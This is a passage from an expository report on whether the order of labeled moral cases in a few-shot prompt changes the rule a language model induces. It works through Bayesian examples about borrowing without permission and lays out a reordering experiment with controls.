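# Order effects when language models learn a moral rule from labeled cases

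## Learning a moral rule from labeled cases

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It can learn a task, including moral judgment, from a few worked examples in its prompt. If the prompt briefly describes three acts, each labeled "wrong" or "acceptable", and then a fourth with no label, the model can label the fourth, often in line with a rule that the first three suggest.

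Labeled cases have to be written in some order, and the choice often matters little. For one well-understood kind of ideal learner, order does not affect the final rule. Whether it affects the rule a language model learns is an empirical question. The question is easy to pose badly, partly because "order" has several meanings here and partly because even an ideal learner revises its rule as it sees more cases.

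### Labeled cases and few-shot prompts

A labeled case is a short description of an act together with a verdict. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), which presents a moral-judgment system named Delphi, lists such pairs under the headings "Situation" and "Morality Judgment". For example, driving on a flat tire is paired with "It's bad", and keeping the gas tank full is paired with "It's good". The three invented cases below are the running example from here on.

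- Ana borrows a colleague's umbrella on a dry afternoon without asking and puts it back before he needs it. *Wrong.*
- Ben sits on a neighbor's garden bench without asking while the neighbor is away. *Wrong.*
- Carla reads a roommate's book without asking and returns it undamaged. *Acceptable.*

A few-shot prompt lists a few solved examples like these and then poses a new question of the same kind. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) writes it as $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n), x_{n+1}$, where each $x$ is an input, each $y$ is its answer, and the last input has no answer yet. In that paper's layout, a tab separates each input from its answer, and a line break separates one example from the next. The model's prediction is the continuation it assigns the highest probability after the final input. The model therefore receives the examples as one string, in a particular order, even when the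 set of examples has no inherent order.

In in-context learning, a model adapts to the examples in its prompt without any change to its weights (the numbers set by training). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, contrasted this with fine-tuning, where a developer changes the weights by training the model further on thousands of labeled examples. The paper's few-shot setting allowed as many examples as fit into the model's input, typically 10 to 100. A one-shot prompt has one example, and a zero-shot prompt has only an instruction.

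"Learning" may be too strong a word. Brown and colleagues said that their terms leave open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or recognizes a pattern it met in training. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, keeps their broad definition but notes that practitioners often mean something narrower, a model that appears to learn something new from its prompt. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) goes further and describes the model as implicitly inferring a mapping from inputs to outputs. Recognition is quite plausible for moral rules, since any large collection of text contains many opinions on questions such as whether it is wrong to borrow things without asking. We can ask whether the same cases in a different order would have led a model to a different rule, regardless of whether it selects among rules it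 already has or builds a new one.

### Reading the rule off probe cases

Nobody can look at a prompt and see which rule the model has taken from it. The usual way in is a probe case, a new and unlabeled case on which the candidate rules disagree. Suppose there are two candidates:

- **Rule A:** any use of another's property without permission is wrong.
- **Rule B:** use without permission is wrong only if the owner loses something.

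If a student uses a classmate's calculator over lunch without asking and puts it back, the act is wrong under rule A and acceptable under rule B, so the model's verdict distinguishes the two rules. If the classmate has to sit an exam without the calculator, the act is wrong under both rules, so the verdict doesn't distinguish them. The second probe is still useful because a model that answers "acceptable" to both versions is following neither rule, but would appear to follow rule B if tested only on the harmless version.

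The induced rule is the rule a learner acts on after seeing the labeled cases. One can infer it from such verdicts or from the learner's own statement of the rule, but the two can disagree, in people as well as in models. Verdicts on any finite set of probes also fit more than one rule. For instance, a rule that exempts books fits the cases of Ana, Ben and Carla perfectly. It helps to give the model the same probes without any labeled cases, to see how it judges them without that influence. Each probe also needs a fresh copy of the prompt, because otherwise the model's first answer stays in the text as one more labeled case.

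### Two rules and three labels

The ideal learner mentioned above is a Bayesian one. The entry on Bayesian models of cognition in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science sets out the parts. A hypothesis has a prior probability, the degree of belief in it before any data. It has a likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the results so that they sum to 1 over all hypotheses, and this gives the posterior probability, the degree of belief after the data:

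$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

Psychologists have used this scheme to explain how people learn, including how they learn rules. *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2008) applied it to people who learn a classification rule from labeled examples, and *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues) drew on it to explain the fine distinctions people make between moral rules. This report uses the scheme only as a standard for comparison.

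Suppose the learner gives rules A and B a prior of 0.5 each and assumes that the labeler makes a mistake 10% of the time, independently from case to case. Without this allowance for mistakes, the label "acceptable" in Carla's case would refute rule A, the label "wrong" in Ana's case would refute rule B, and the learner would have no hypothesis left. Goodman and colleagues built a similar allowance into their model by giving each example a small probability of being an outlier, so a rule's likelihood falls exponentially with the number of examples it misclassifies.

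All three cases are harmless uses without permission, so under rule A the label is "wrong" with probability 0.9 and "acceptable" with probability 0.1. Under rule B these probabilities are reversed. Ana's case is labeled "wrong". Multiplying each rule's prior by the probability of that label gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for rule A and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for rule B, so the posterior for A is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9. This becomes the prior for Ben's case, where the label "wrong" raises it to 0.81 / 0.82, or about 0.988. Carla's label, "acceptable", lowers it back to 0.9.

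If Carla comes first, her label lowers the probability of rule A from 0.5 to 0.1. Ana's label then raises it back to 0.5, and Ben's raises it to 0.9.

| Order of the labels | A after one case | A after two | A after three |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong, wrong, acceptable | 0.9 | 0.988 | 0.9 |
| wrong, acceptable, wrong | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| acceptable, wrong, wrong | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The paths differ a lot but end at the same probability. Each "wrong" label multiplies the odds of rule A against rule B by 9, and each "acceptable" label divides them by 9, so the order of the labels doesn't affect the final odds. Two multiplications and one division leave odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.9 for rule A. The learner therefore only needs to count how many labels would have to be mistakes under each rule, which is one for rule A and two for rule B.

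The order of the cases also makes no difference when the prior is uneven. In the model of Goodman and colleagues, the prior favors rules that take fewer symbols to express. Rule B has an extra condition, so such a learner might well start with a probability of 0.7 on rule A. It would then finish at about 0.955 instead of 0.9 in every order.

What does such a learner expect of a new harmless case, say the borrowed calculator? It does not have to settle on a rule first. It can let each rule make its prediction and weight the prediction by the rule's posterior, a step that the textbook chapter *Generalization* calls hypothesis averaging. The result is the posterior predictive, the learner's probability for the next observation averaged over the hypotheses it still entertains:

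$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

So the learner expects the label "wrong" with probability 0.82, whichever case came first. This is lower than 0.9, the learner's confidence that the act is wrong by the correct rule, because labels are sometimes mistaken. The posterior predictive is the more useful quantity for language models because we can often see a model's probability for the next word, but we can't directly observe its posterior over rules.

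### Exchangeability

The order of the cases does not affect what the learner concludes, because the learner assumes that every ordering of the same observations is equally probable. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, illustrate it with a trial of a headache drug on 100 patients, whose design guarantees that the outcomes do not depend on the order in which the doctors see the patients. With labeled cases, each observation is a case together with its verdict, so Carla's verdict must move with her case when the cases are shuffled. Pairing her verdict with Ben's case would change the data.

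The running example satisfies the assumption because the product of the learner's probabilities for the successive labels is 0.045 in both orders. With "acceptable" last, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.82 and about 0.11. With "acceptable" first, they are 0.5, 0.18 and 0.5.

Exchangeable observations need not be independent of each other. At the outset the learner gives the label "wrong" a probability of 0.5, and after a single "wrong" it gives the next one 0.82, which is exactly what learning from examples amounts to. The labels are independent only once the rule is fixed. In symbols, with $\theta$ for the unknown rule and $\pi$ for the prior, Falck and colleagues write the probability of a sequence as

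$$p(z_1, \dots, z_n) = \int \left( \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(z_i \mid \theta) \right) \pi(\theta)\, d\theta$$

The order of the observations does not matter because the part in brackets is a product. Conversely, the statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that, under mild conditions, any predictor that treats its observations as exchangeable can be written in this form, as if it held a prior over hidden hypotheses and updated it by Bayes' rule. A language model might therefore behave like a Bayesian learner without containing anything that looks like rule A or rule B. If its predictions depend on the order of the cases, it is not a Bayesian learner that treats the cases as exchangeable, even if its individual verdicts are sensible.

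That last qualification matters. Falck and colleagues point out that researchers studying in-context learning routinely assume, often without saying so, that the examples in a prompt are independent draws from one source, and independent draws are always exchangeable. The design of a drug trial ensures exchangeability, but nothing similar ensures it for a list of moral cases that someone has arranged, perhaps with the clearest case first or the exception last. A learner who suspects such an arrangement may have good reason to pay attention to the order.

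### Order effects, recency and primacy

An order effect is a difference in the final judgment caused only by the order in which the same material was presented. A difference partway through is not an order effect if the learner has seen different evidence by then. For example, after two cases, a Bayesian learner would assign rule A a probability of 0.988 in one order and 0.5 in another.

A recency effect is an order effect in which later material weighs more than earlier material. For example, a learner might halve the weight of everything so far each time a new case arrives, by halving the logarithm of the odds and then adding the new case at full strength. This learner ends with a probability of about 0.37 for rule A if Carla's "acceptable" comes last, and about 0.94 if it comes first. It then expects "wrong" for the borrowed calculator with probability 0.39 if Carla's case came last and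 0.85 if it came first, so the same three cases lead to opposite verdicts.

In a primacy effect, earlier material has more weight. A learner that gives each new case half the weight of the one before ends up with the same two numbers reversed, 0.94 with "acceptable" last and 0.37 with "acceptable" first. Reordering the cases changes both learners' verdicts by the same amount, so only the direction of the change distinguishes them.

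### Three things called "order"

So far "order" has meant the sequence of the labeled cases. For few-shot prompts in general, *Order Matters* (2025) defines order sensitivity as the variation in accuracy that comes from permuting a fixed set of examples. It distinguishes this from selection sensitivity, the variation that comes from changing the set while the arrangement stays fixed. The distinction is needed because changing the examples changes the evidence, and a Bayesian learner should respond if, for example, someone replaces Carla's book with a lawnmower that comes back broken.

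Studies of moral judgment in language models also use "order" to mean the sequence of considerations within a single case. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) have a simulated user describe a dilemma and give one reason for an action and one against it, and they vary which reason comes first. In Carla's case, the user could mention first either that she never asked or that the book came back undamaged. The model sees no other cases and no labels, so it has no rule to induce. Sensitivity to this kind of order reflects how a model weighs reasons, and it may or may not accompany sensitivity to the order of labeled cases.

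The word can also refer to the answer options. A question that ends "wrong or acceptable?" prints "wrong" first. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, observes that a yes/no answer to a moral question fuses three separate things: the verdict, the word that expresses it, and the place where that word stood among the printed options. A model with a pull toward the first-printed option would lean toward "wrong" on the borrowed calculator however one arranged Ana, Ben and Carla. A careless reader could mistake that lean for rule A. (An "ordering" of moral values, the subject of *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), is something else again: a ranking of values, with no sequence of presentation involved.)

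## When the order of cases may rationally matter

A learner that doesn't assume the cases are exchangeable can follow Bayes' rule exactly and still infer different moral rules from the same three cases in different orders. So before we count an order effect against a language model, we need to know whether it had any reason to treat the cases as exchangeable.

### De Finetti's theorem

In symbols, with $z_i$ for a case together with its verdict, exchangeability requires that for every length $n$ and every rearrangement $\sigma$ of the numbers 1 to $n$,

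$$P(Z_1 = z_1, \dots, Z_n = z_n) = P(Z_1 = z_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, Z_n = z_{\sigma(n)})$$

De Finetti's theorem is easiest to state for bare labels, with 1 for "wrong" and 0 for "acceptable". Suppose that the sequence of labels continues forever and that the condition above holds at every length. Then there is exactly one probability distribution $\pi$ over the numbers from 0 to 1 such that any particular run of $n$ labels, $k$ of them 1s, has the probability

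$$P(y_1, \dots, y_n) = \int_0^1 \theta^k (1-\theta)^{n-k}\, d\pi(\theta)$$

The labels behave as if someone drew a hidden number $\theta$ once from $\pi$, then set each label by tossing a coin that lands on 1 with probability $\theta$. Given $\theta$, the tosses are independent, and the long-run share of 1s is $\theta$.

A learner with a Beta(1,1) prior starts out treating every value of $\theta$ as equally likely. After seeing $k$ 1s among $n$ labels, it assigns probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$ to the next label being 1. The sequence 1,1,0,0 then has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 × 2/5 = 1/30, and 1,0,1,0 has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 2/5 = 1/30. The integral gives the same number for both because it depends only on the count of 1s. After either sequence, the learner assigns probability 1/2 to the next label being 1.

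Exchangeability guarantees a hidden $\theta$ only if the sequence could go on forever. For example, suppose a quiz writer always picks one wrong act and one acceptable act and tosses a coin to decide which comes first. Both orders have probability 1/2, so the pair is exchangeable, but no hidden $\theta$ can produce it. Two 1s never occur, which would require $\theta = 0$, and two 0s never occur, which would require $\theta = 1$. A similar problem arises whenever the author of a few-shot prompt deliberately balances the labels. The order of such a pair still has no bearing on what the learner should conclude, even though the labels cannot be modeled as independent tosses of a coin with unknown bias $\theta$.

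### What coherence requires

If a learner is coherent, meaning that its probabilities obey the usual laws and it updates by Bayes' rule, the order in which it hears a fixed set of facts never matters. Conditioning on one fact and then on another gives the same result as conditioning on both at once. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018) includes a proof that covers even vague evidence. This result is narrower than the claim, sometimes made, that a coherent learner must ignore order altogether.

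A case's position in the prompt can itself be evidence. If each case carries a date, shuffling the lines doesn't change the dates, and a coherent learner should reach the same rule from any arrangement. But if only the order of the lines shows which case came first, shuffling them changes the evidence. Whether that order is relevant depends on the learner's prior, and it's easy to describe priors for which it is.

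Suppose a teacher labels the first case very carefully and the others less so, so that the first label is mistaken 1% of the time and each later label 20% of the time. A first label of "wrong" multiplies the odds of rule A (any use without permission is wrong) against rule B (only harmful use is) by 99, while a later "wrong" multiplies them by only 4. If Carla's case, labeled "acceptable", comes last, the odds are 99 × 4 ÷ 4 = 99, which gives rule A a probability of 0.99. If it comes first, the odds are 4 × 4 ÷ 99 ≈ 0.16, a probability of 0.14. A student who knows this teacher should therefore show a large primacy effect. Other teachers put the most important case last, and their students should give more weight to the end.

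Now suppose that the labels come from a community over several decades, in chronological order, and that its standard may have changed. Between one case and the next there is a 20% chance that the community reconsiders and settles on rule A or rule B with equal probability. A label from $j$ steps back bears on the present standard only if the community has not reconsidered since, which has probability $0.8^j$. Otherwise the old label tells us nothing about the present. If rule A is in force now, the probability that the label $j$ steps back reads "wrong" is therefore

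$$0.8^j \times 0.9 + (1 - 0.8^j) \times 0.5$$

and if rule B is in force now, 0.1 takes the place of 0.9. For the latest label this gives 0.9 against 0.1, a ratio of 9. One step back the ratio is 0.82 to 0.18, or about 4.6, and two steps back it is about 3.1. Any chance of change at all, however small, makes older labels weaker evidence about the present.

The learner can't multiply these ratios, because each applies to a label on its own and two labels can fall on the same side of a change. Instead, before each label after the first, the learner moves its probability for rule A from $p$ to $0.8p + 0.1$, and then applies Bayes' rule. It finishes at 0.45 for rule A if Carla comes last and at 0.94 if she comes first. This recency effect is about as large as the one in the earlier learner that halved its old evidence at every step, but here it results from correct inference.

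Order can also matter when judges follow precedent. Suppose that each judge after the first repeats the previous verdict half of the time without looking at the case, and otherwise applies the rule with the usual 10% of mistakes. A repeated "wrong" is weak evidence, because its probability is 0.95 under rule A and 0.55 under rule B. A verdict that differs from the previous one can't be a copy, so it keeps its full likelihood ratio of 9. If the two "wrong" verdicts are adjacent, at either end of the list, the second may be a copy, and the learner finishes with a probability of 0.63 for rule A. That probability is 0.9 if Carla's case separates them. An experimenter who only reversed the list would not detect this effect.

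| What the learner believes about the cases | wrong, wrong, acceptable | wrong, acceptable, wrong | acceptable, wrong, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every ordering is equally probable | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| A teacher takes most care over the first label | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| The standard may change between cases | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Judges often copy the previous verdict | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.63 |

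The numbers are the probability of rule A after all three labels. In the third row, they are the probability that rule A was the standard at the time of the last case. Order can matter even more in a legal system where earlier decisions bind later courts, because the first decision helps settle what the rule is. If a court had heard Carla's case first, the rule to be learned might have been different.

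### Uncertain labels

So far the learner has known for certain what each label reads. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed an update rule for evidence that is less clear than that, such as a verdict in faded handwriting. Let $E_1, E_2, \dots$ be the possible readings, $p$ the learner's old probabilities and $q$ the new ones. In the notation of *A Further Look at the Bayes Blind Spot* (2022), the new probability of any hypothesis $H$ is

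$$q(H) = \sum_i q(E_i)\, p(H \mid E_i)$$

The faded label changes the probability of each reading, and the probability of $H$ given a reading stays where it was.

Updates of this kind can depend on order. Suppose Ana's label has faded, and the learner starts with even odds on whether it reads "wrong" or "acceptable". Rule A has a probability of 0.9 if the label reads "wrong" and 0.1 if it reads "acceptable". One clerk examines the label and leaves the learner 80% sure that it reads "wrong", while a second clerk's examination leaves the learner 30% sure. The later examination replaces the earlier one, so rule A ends at 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34 if the second clerk comes last, and at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 if the first clerk does. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) treats this order dependence as well known and credits it to Diaconis and Zabell.

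The standard reply is that the clerks did not supply the same evidence in the two orders. The strength of evidence can be measured by the Bayes factor, the ratio of the new odds to the old. Moving the learner from 50% to 80% requires a factor of 4, but moving it from 30% to 80% requires about 9.3, so the first clerk's examination was much more persuasive when it came second. If each examination instead has a fixed strength, with a factor of 4 for the first clerk and 3/7 for the second, the odds that the label reads "wrong" are 12 to 7 in either order, and rule A ends at a probability of 0.61. The result that order makes no difference when updates are specified by Bayes factors goes back to the philosopher Hartry Field.

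The ratio has to be a ratio of odds. Wagner (2021), in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's "Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability"*, reports that Jeffrey made a subtle error here by using "relevance quotients", which are ratios of new to old probabilities, and later found the remedy. Multiplying by a quotient can give a probability above 1. The first clerk's quotient is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, which would raise a learner's probability of 0.7 to 1.12.

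When the labels in a prompt are hedged, whether their order should matter depends largely on whether the hedge reports a belief or a piece of evidence. If a label says "I am now 80% sure this was wrong," a later report of the same kind may properly replace it. But evidence such as "The handwriting favors 'wrong' by four to one" should count the same wherever it appears.

### The "text is not exchangeable" defense

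Very little of the text a language model learns from is in random order. Stories run forward in time, textbooks put easy examples before hard ones, and people often start lists with what matters most to them. Falck and colleagues argue that in-context learning is not Bayesian, but they acknowledge that models are usually trained on text whose order changes its meaning.

One can build a serious defense of order-sensitive models on this. A good Bayesian about text would spread its prior over many kinds of document, most of them not exchangeable, and three labeled cases are far too few to rule those out. Its prediction is an average over the kinds of document still in play, so order will generally affect its verdicts as long as some order-dependent kind keeps some weight. On this view the experimenter who shuffles Ana, Ben and Carla knows that the order is arbitrary, but the model doesn't, since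 the prompt contains no word about it. (Some writers defend human order effects in moral judgment along similar lines, as updating on earlier cases.)

The theory of in-context learning allows for such a learner. A 2021 Bayesian account by Xie and colleagues assumes that training documents come from a hidden Markov model, a process in which each hidden state depends on the one before. Falck and colleagues observe that a Bayesian learner trained on such documents does not assume that the examples in a prompt are exchangeable. But they add that the account's other assumptions make this learner behave much as if it did, which weakens the account's support for large order effects.

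A model that ignored order would also do worse on some tasks. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) restarted the position numbers in the input of the language model Qwen2.5-7B at each example, changing nothing else. When the task was to predict the next symbol from an unordered set, the variance of the predictions across orderings fell by a factor of about 21, and the prediction loss rose only from 0.616 to 0.636. In a control task where the first example had a special meaning, the loss rose from 0.12 to 0.66. Chlon and colleagues therefore warn against averaging over orderings when the material is a chronology or when the first example changes the label.

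Neither task involved moral judgment, and the result only partly supports the defense. Information about position is clearly useful, but order also affected the unaltered model's predictions in the symbol task, where it was meaningless. For the defense to succeed, responding to order must be useful on average, and the model must also do so because of the kind of text it infers it is processing and stop when it gets evidence that the inference is wrong.

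### The shuffled-order prediction

That requirement gives us a test. Suppose we tell a learner, credibly, that someone shuffled the labeled cases at random before writing them down. Let $s$ be the cases in the order shown, $y$ the verdict on the probe case, and $P$ the learner's probabilities for the cases in their original order. Every rearrangement of $s$ is equally likely to have been the original, so

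$$P(s, y \mid \text{shuffled}) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\sigma} P(\sigma(s), y)$$

The sum runs over all rearrangements of $s$, so its value, and therefore the learner's prediction for $y$, is the same whichever rearrangement we start from. This requires no assumptions about teachers, changing standards or precedents. Any coherent learner who believes the cases were shuffled should ignore their order.

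Take the learner who thinks that the community's standard may have changed. If it believes that the cases are in their original order, it expects the label "wrong" for the borrowed calculator with probability 0.47 when Carla comes last and 0.78 when she comes first. Once it knows about the shuffle, it expects "wrong" with probability 0.65 in every order. (The figure is lower than the 0.82 for a fixed standard because the community may still have changed its mind, and the learner can no longer tell in which direction.)

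The claim that the cases were shuffled must be credible, because people sometimes write "in no particular order" above a list even when they have put their favorite first. Some doubt should still leave only a small order effect. If the learner is initially 90% confident that the cases were shuffled, the gap between the two orders shrinks from 0.31 to about 0.03.

A fair experiment would present the same cases in several orders, both with no remark about order and with a believable statement that the order is random. It would also need a version that says the cases are chronological and the standard may change over time. The defense that order can rationally matter predicts a larger recency effect in this version. Without it, we couldn't rule out that any extra sentence about order makes a model's answers vary less with order.

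No published study appears to have made this comparison, with moral cases or any others. Falck and colleagues came closest. Their prompts described the data as "independent, identically distributed", which implies exchangeability, but the models' predictions still drifted over long runs of self-generated data, violating the martingale property. This counts somewhat against the defense, though drift in generated data is different from sensitivity to reordering. The study also had no matching prompts without the description, so we can't tell whether the description reduced the drift.

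Plain instructions to ignore order seem to have little effect. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, had six models rate texts on a five-point scale and varied the order in which the prompt listed the five ratings. When they told the models to ignore that order, the average bias toward particular positions was still 99% as strong. The study varied the order of answer options, not labeled cases. The instruction also gave the models no information about how the order came about, so a Bayesian about text could make little use of it.

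The strongest evidence against a rational explanation of order effects comes from a task where order gives no clue to the answer. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave fifteen models lists of 2,000 short items, such as positive and negative reviews, and asked which label was more common. The majority label is the same whether the items are listed by date, arranged for teaching or shuffled. Yet every model's accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between the best and worst of seven arrangements, although two of the models seldom gave a valid answer. Large gaps remained when three of the models were given prompts that urged attention to every item or suggested counting in groups.

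Chen and colleagues then read the 222 available reasoning traces (the working that some models write out before answering) for wrong answers. In 72% of them, the model mainly mentioned consecutive items from the start of the list and typically stopped within the first 200. No belief about the nature of text justifies this, which looks like a failure to use the whole list. A model that fails this way would keep favoring early items even if we firmly assured it that the order was random. It is much less clear whether the same failure affects a prompt with three or ten moral cases. The effect was still visible with 100 items, but it tended to shrink as the lists got shorter and the majorities clearer.

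## Testing a model by reordering the same cases

A prompt with a handful of moral cases is much shorter than the lists on which the models of Chen and colleagues failed, so it needs its own test. The direct test is to change only the order of the prompt's contents and check whether the verdicts on new cases change. The experiments that developed this method mostly used exam questions, retrieved documents and strings of symbols. We can learn from them how to run the test and roughly how large an effect to look for, but they are not evidence about moral cases.

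### The procedure

A fourth labeled case balances the running example:

- Dev uses a cousin's bicycle pump without asking and hangs it back on its hook. *Acceptable.*

All four acts are harmless uses without permission, two labeled wrong and two labeled not wrong. Rule A says any use without permission is wrong, and rule B says only harmful use is. Two of the labels must be mistakes under either rule, so a Bayesian learner that treats the cases as exchangeable ends with a probability of 0.5 for each rule, whatever order the cases come in. The test has five steps.

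1. Fix the wording of the four cases and keep each verdict attached to its case.
2. List the orders. Four cases have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24, few enough to run them all. Eight cases have 40,320, so the experimenter has to draw a sample, preferably before seeing any answers, and give the same sample to every model.
3. After each arrangement, ask about both versions of the borrowed calculator, each in a fresh copy of the prompt.
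4. Record the verdict and, if the model's provider reveals it, the probability of each verdict word.
5. Compare the 24 answers to each probe.

Shuffling can damage a prompt whose parts refer to each other. If Ben's case began "Ben does the same with a garden bench", it would make sense only after Ana's. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) tested 18 models that accept both text and images. They had to drop 52 of the 70 questions in one set of picture puzzles because the wording mentioned a picture's position.

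In step 4, a model can also assign some probability to words other than the two verdicts. When Chlon and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B to continue random strings of two symbols, it put about 9% of its probability on other outputs after four examples, and less than 0.1% after 256. A study of short prompts should therefore report the probability assigned to other words as well as the ratio of "wrong" to "acceptable".

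### A learner that forgets

It's easier to interpret the results of this test if we first run it on a learner whose workings we know. Let $p$ be the learner's probability that the next label is "wrong", starting at 0.5. After each label it computes

$$p_{\text{new}} = 0.7p + 0.3z$$

where $z$ is 1 for "wrong" and 0 for "acceptable". Every label pulls $p$ 30% of the way toward itself. The labels 1,1,0,0 take the learner from 0.5 to 0.65, 0.755, 0.53 and finally 0.37. The labels 0,0,1,1 take it to 0.35, 0.245, 0.47 and 0.63. So it calls the borrowed calculator acceptable in one case and wrong in the other, after the same four cases. The Beta(1,1) learner, the one used earlier to illustrate de Finetti's theorem, says 0.5 both times.

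| Labels in order | Forgetting learner | Beta(1,1) learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1,1,0,0 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 1,0,1,0 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 0,1,1,0 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 1,0,0,1 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 0,1,0,1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 0,0,1,1 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

Each row covers four of the 24 orders, because swapping Ana with Ben, or Carla with Dev, doesn't change the sequence of labels.

Both learners move toward each new label, but the Beta learner's steps get shorter. It moves a third of the way toward the first label, then a quarter, a fifth and a sixth of the way toward the next three. Each step reduces the weight of the earlier labels just enough that all four end with a weight of 1/6. The forgetting learner's steps never shrink, so its labels end with weights of 0.10, 0.15, 0.21 and 0.30 from first to last. The weight of its starting probability also falls, from 0.24 after four labels to less than 0.03 after ten.

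Several researchers have described language models using similar learners. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) raises the old posterior to a power $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 before each update. With two rules, this multiplies the logarithm of the odds by $\gamma$, so $\gamma = 0.5$ gives the learner that halved its old evidence at every step. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) uses a single number $\beta$ that also allows for primacy. A positive value favors recent evidence, a negative value favors early evidence, and zero gives exact accumulation.

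The direction of the effect seems to vary with the task. On an arithmetic task, *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found recency weighting in every model it measured, with the influence of the starting belief shrinking geometrically, as it does in the forgetting learner. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) found that evidence moved the stated beliefs of four models, counting two modes of one model separately, further when it came first. It placed the same short piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth among ten items and filled the other nine places with the same neutral padding in the same order.

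That design would work for moral cases too. We could move Carla's case through a list of labeled cases about, say, punctuality, which have no bearing on either property rule. Because only one informative case would move, we could see how much weight each position carries. We would still need the full shuffle to detect effects that depend on which informative cases are next to each other.

### Controls

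A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so some of the variation between orders would occur without any reordering. Running a single order repeatedly measures this noise floor. Paruchuri and colleagues did this with two Gemini models at temperature 0, a setting at which a model should always choose its most probable next word, though hosted models still vary a little. They used medical questions, each with several retrieved passages. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave more than one answer to 20% of the questions across six orders of the passages, and to 11% across six runs of one order. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 21% and 15%. More than half of the apparent order sensitivity in these results could therefore be noise, which a study without repeated runs would have reported as an order effect.

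If a provider doesn't reveal probabilities, the experimenter has to estimate them by counting answers, which adds sampling noise. Suppose we draw 20 answers for each order from a learner that ignores order and says "wrong" half the time. The measured frequencies will have a standard deviation of about 0.11 across orders. The forgetting learner's true standard deviation over all 24 orders is 0.086, so with 20 answers per order, a learner that ignores order can look more sensitive to it than one that forgets. With 100 answers per order, the sampling error falls to 0.05.

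The position of the labels needs balancing as well. In the majority-label task of Chen and colleagues, models generally did best when items with the majority label came first, and over half of the models did worst when those items stood in the middle. An experimenter who happens to end most prompts with "acceptable" could mistake a pull toward the last label for a belief in rule B. Running all 24 orders solves this, since each label then comes last 12 times. A random sample may not: about 9% of random samples of four orders end with the same label every time. If there is only time for four orders, these are a good choice:

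- Ana, Ben, Dev, Carla
- Ben, Carla, Ana, Dev
- Carla, Dev, Ben, Ana
- Dev, Ana, Carla, Ben

Each case appears once in every position and once directly after every other case, so this set of orders also gives some protection against adjacency effects, such as the judges copying the previous verdict. We can compare orders with the same label sequence to tell whether the model responds to the labels or to the cases themselves. The forgetting learner gives identical answers for all of these orders, but a language model might not, perhaps because the last case in one of them resembles the probe.

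Studies that compare reordering examples with replacing them need a standard starting order. *Order Matters* sorts the labels alphabetically, then sorts the examples alphabetically within each label, so that it can apply the same permutation to different sets of examples. This is a sensible way to separate the two kinds of change, but testing a model only on the starting order is risky. "Acceptable" precedes "wrong" in the alphabet, so all the acceptable cases would come first, and the forgetting learner would end at 0.63 on every set with two cases of each kind.

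The question after the probe should name the two verdicts in the same order throughout, or the test will mix the effect of verdict order with the effect of case order. A separate run can swap the verdicts. Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, handles this well in a study of text classification by changing each option's place in the list while keeping its identifier, and by using repeated identical requests as a baseline.

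Half of the runs should include a believable statement that someone shuffled the cases. Just mentioning order may not help. When Paruchuri and colleagues added a short disclaimer about order to the prompts of five models, the share of questions whose answers changed rose by 2 percentage points on average. None of their tasks involved moral cases.

Finally, the experimenter should infer the rule from both the model's verdicts and its own statement. To get the statement, the experimenter asks the model, in a fresh copy of the prompt, for the rule behind the labels. Someone who doesn't know the order then classifies the answer as rule A, rule B or something else. Comparing the words themselves would be useless. In the open-ended tasks of Paruchuri and colleagues, the wording changed with order for 81% to 99% of the items. When a judge model compared the meanings, the median share of items that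 changed fell to about 28% for the leading commercial models and 62% for the open-weight models. The experimenter could also put the stated rule in another fresh copy of the prompt, without the labeled cases, and check whether it leads to the same verdict on the calculator. A mismatch would suggest that the model doesn't act on the rule it states.

### Flips, spreads and distances

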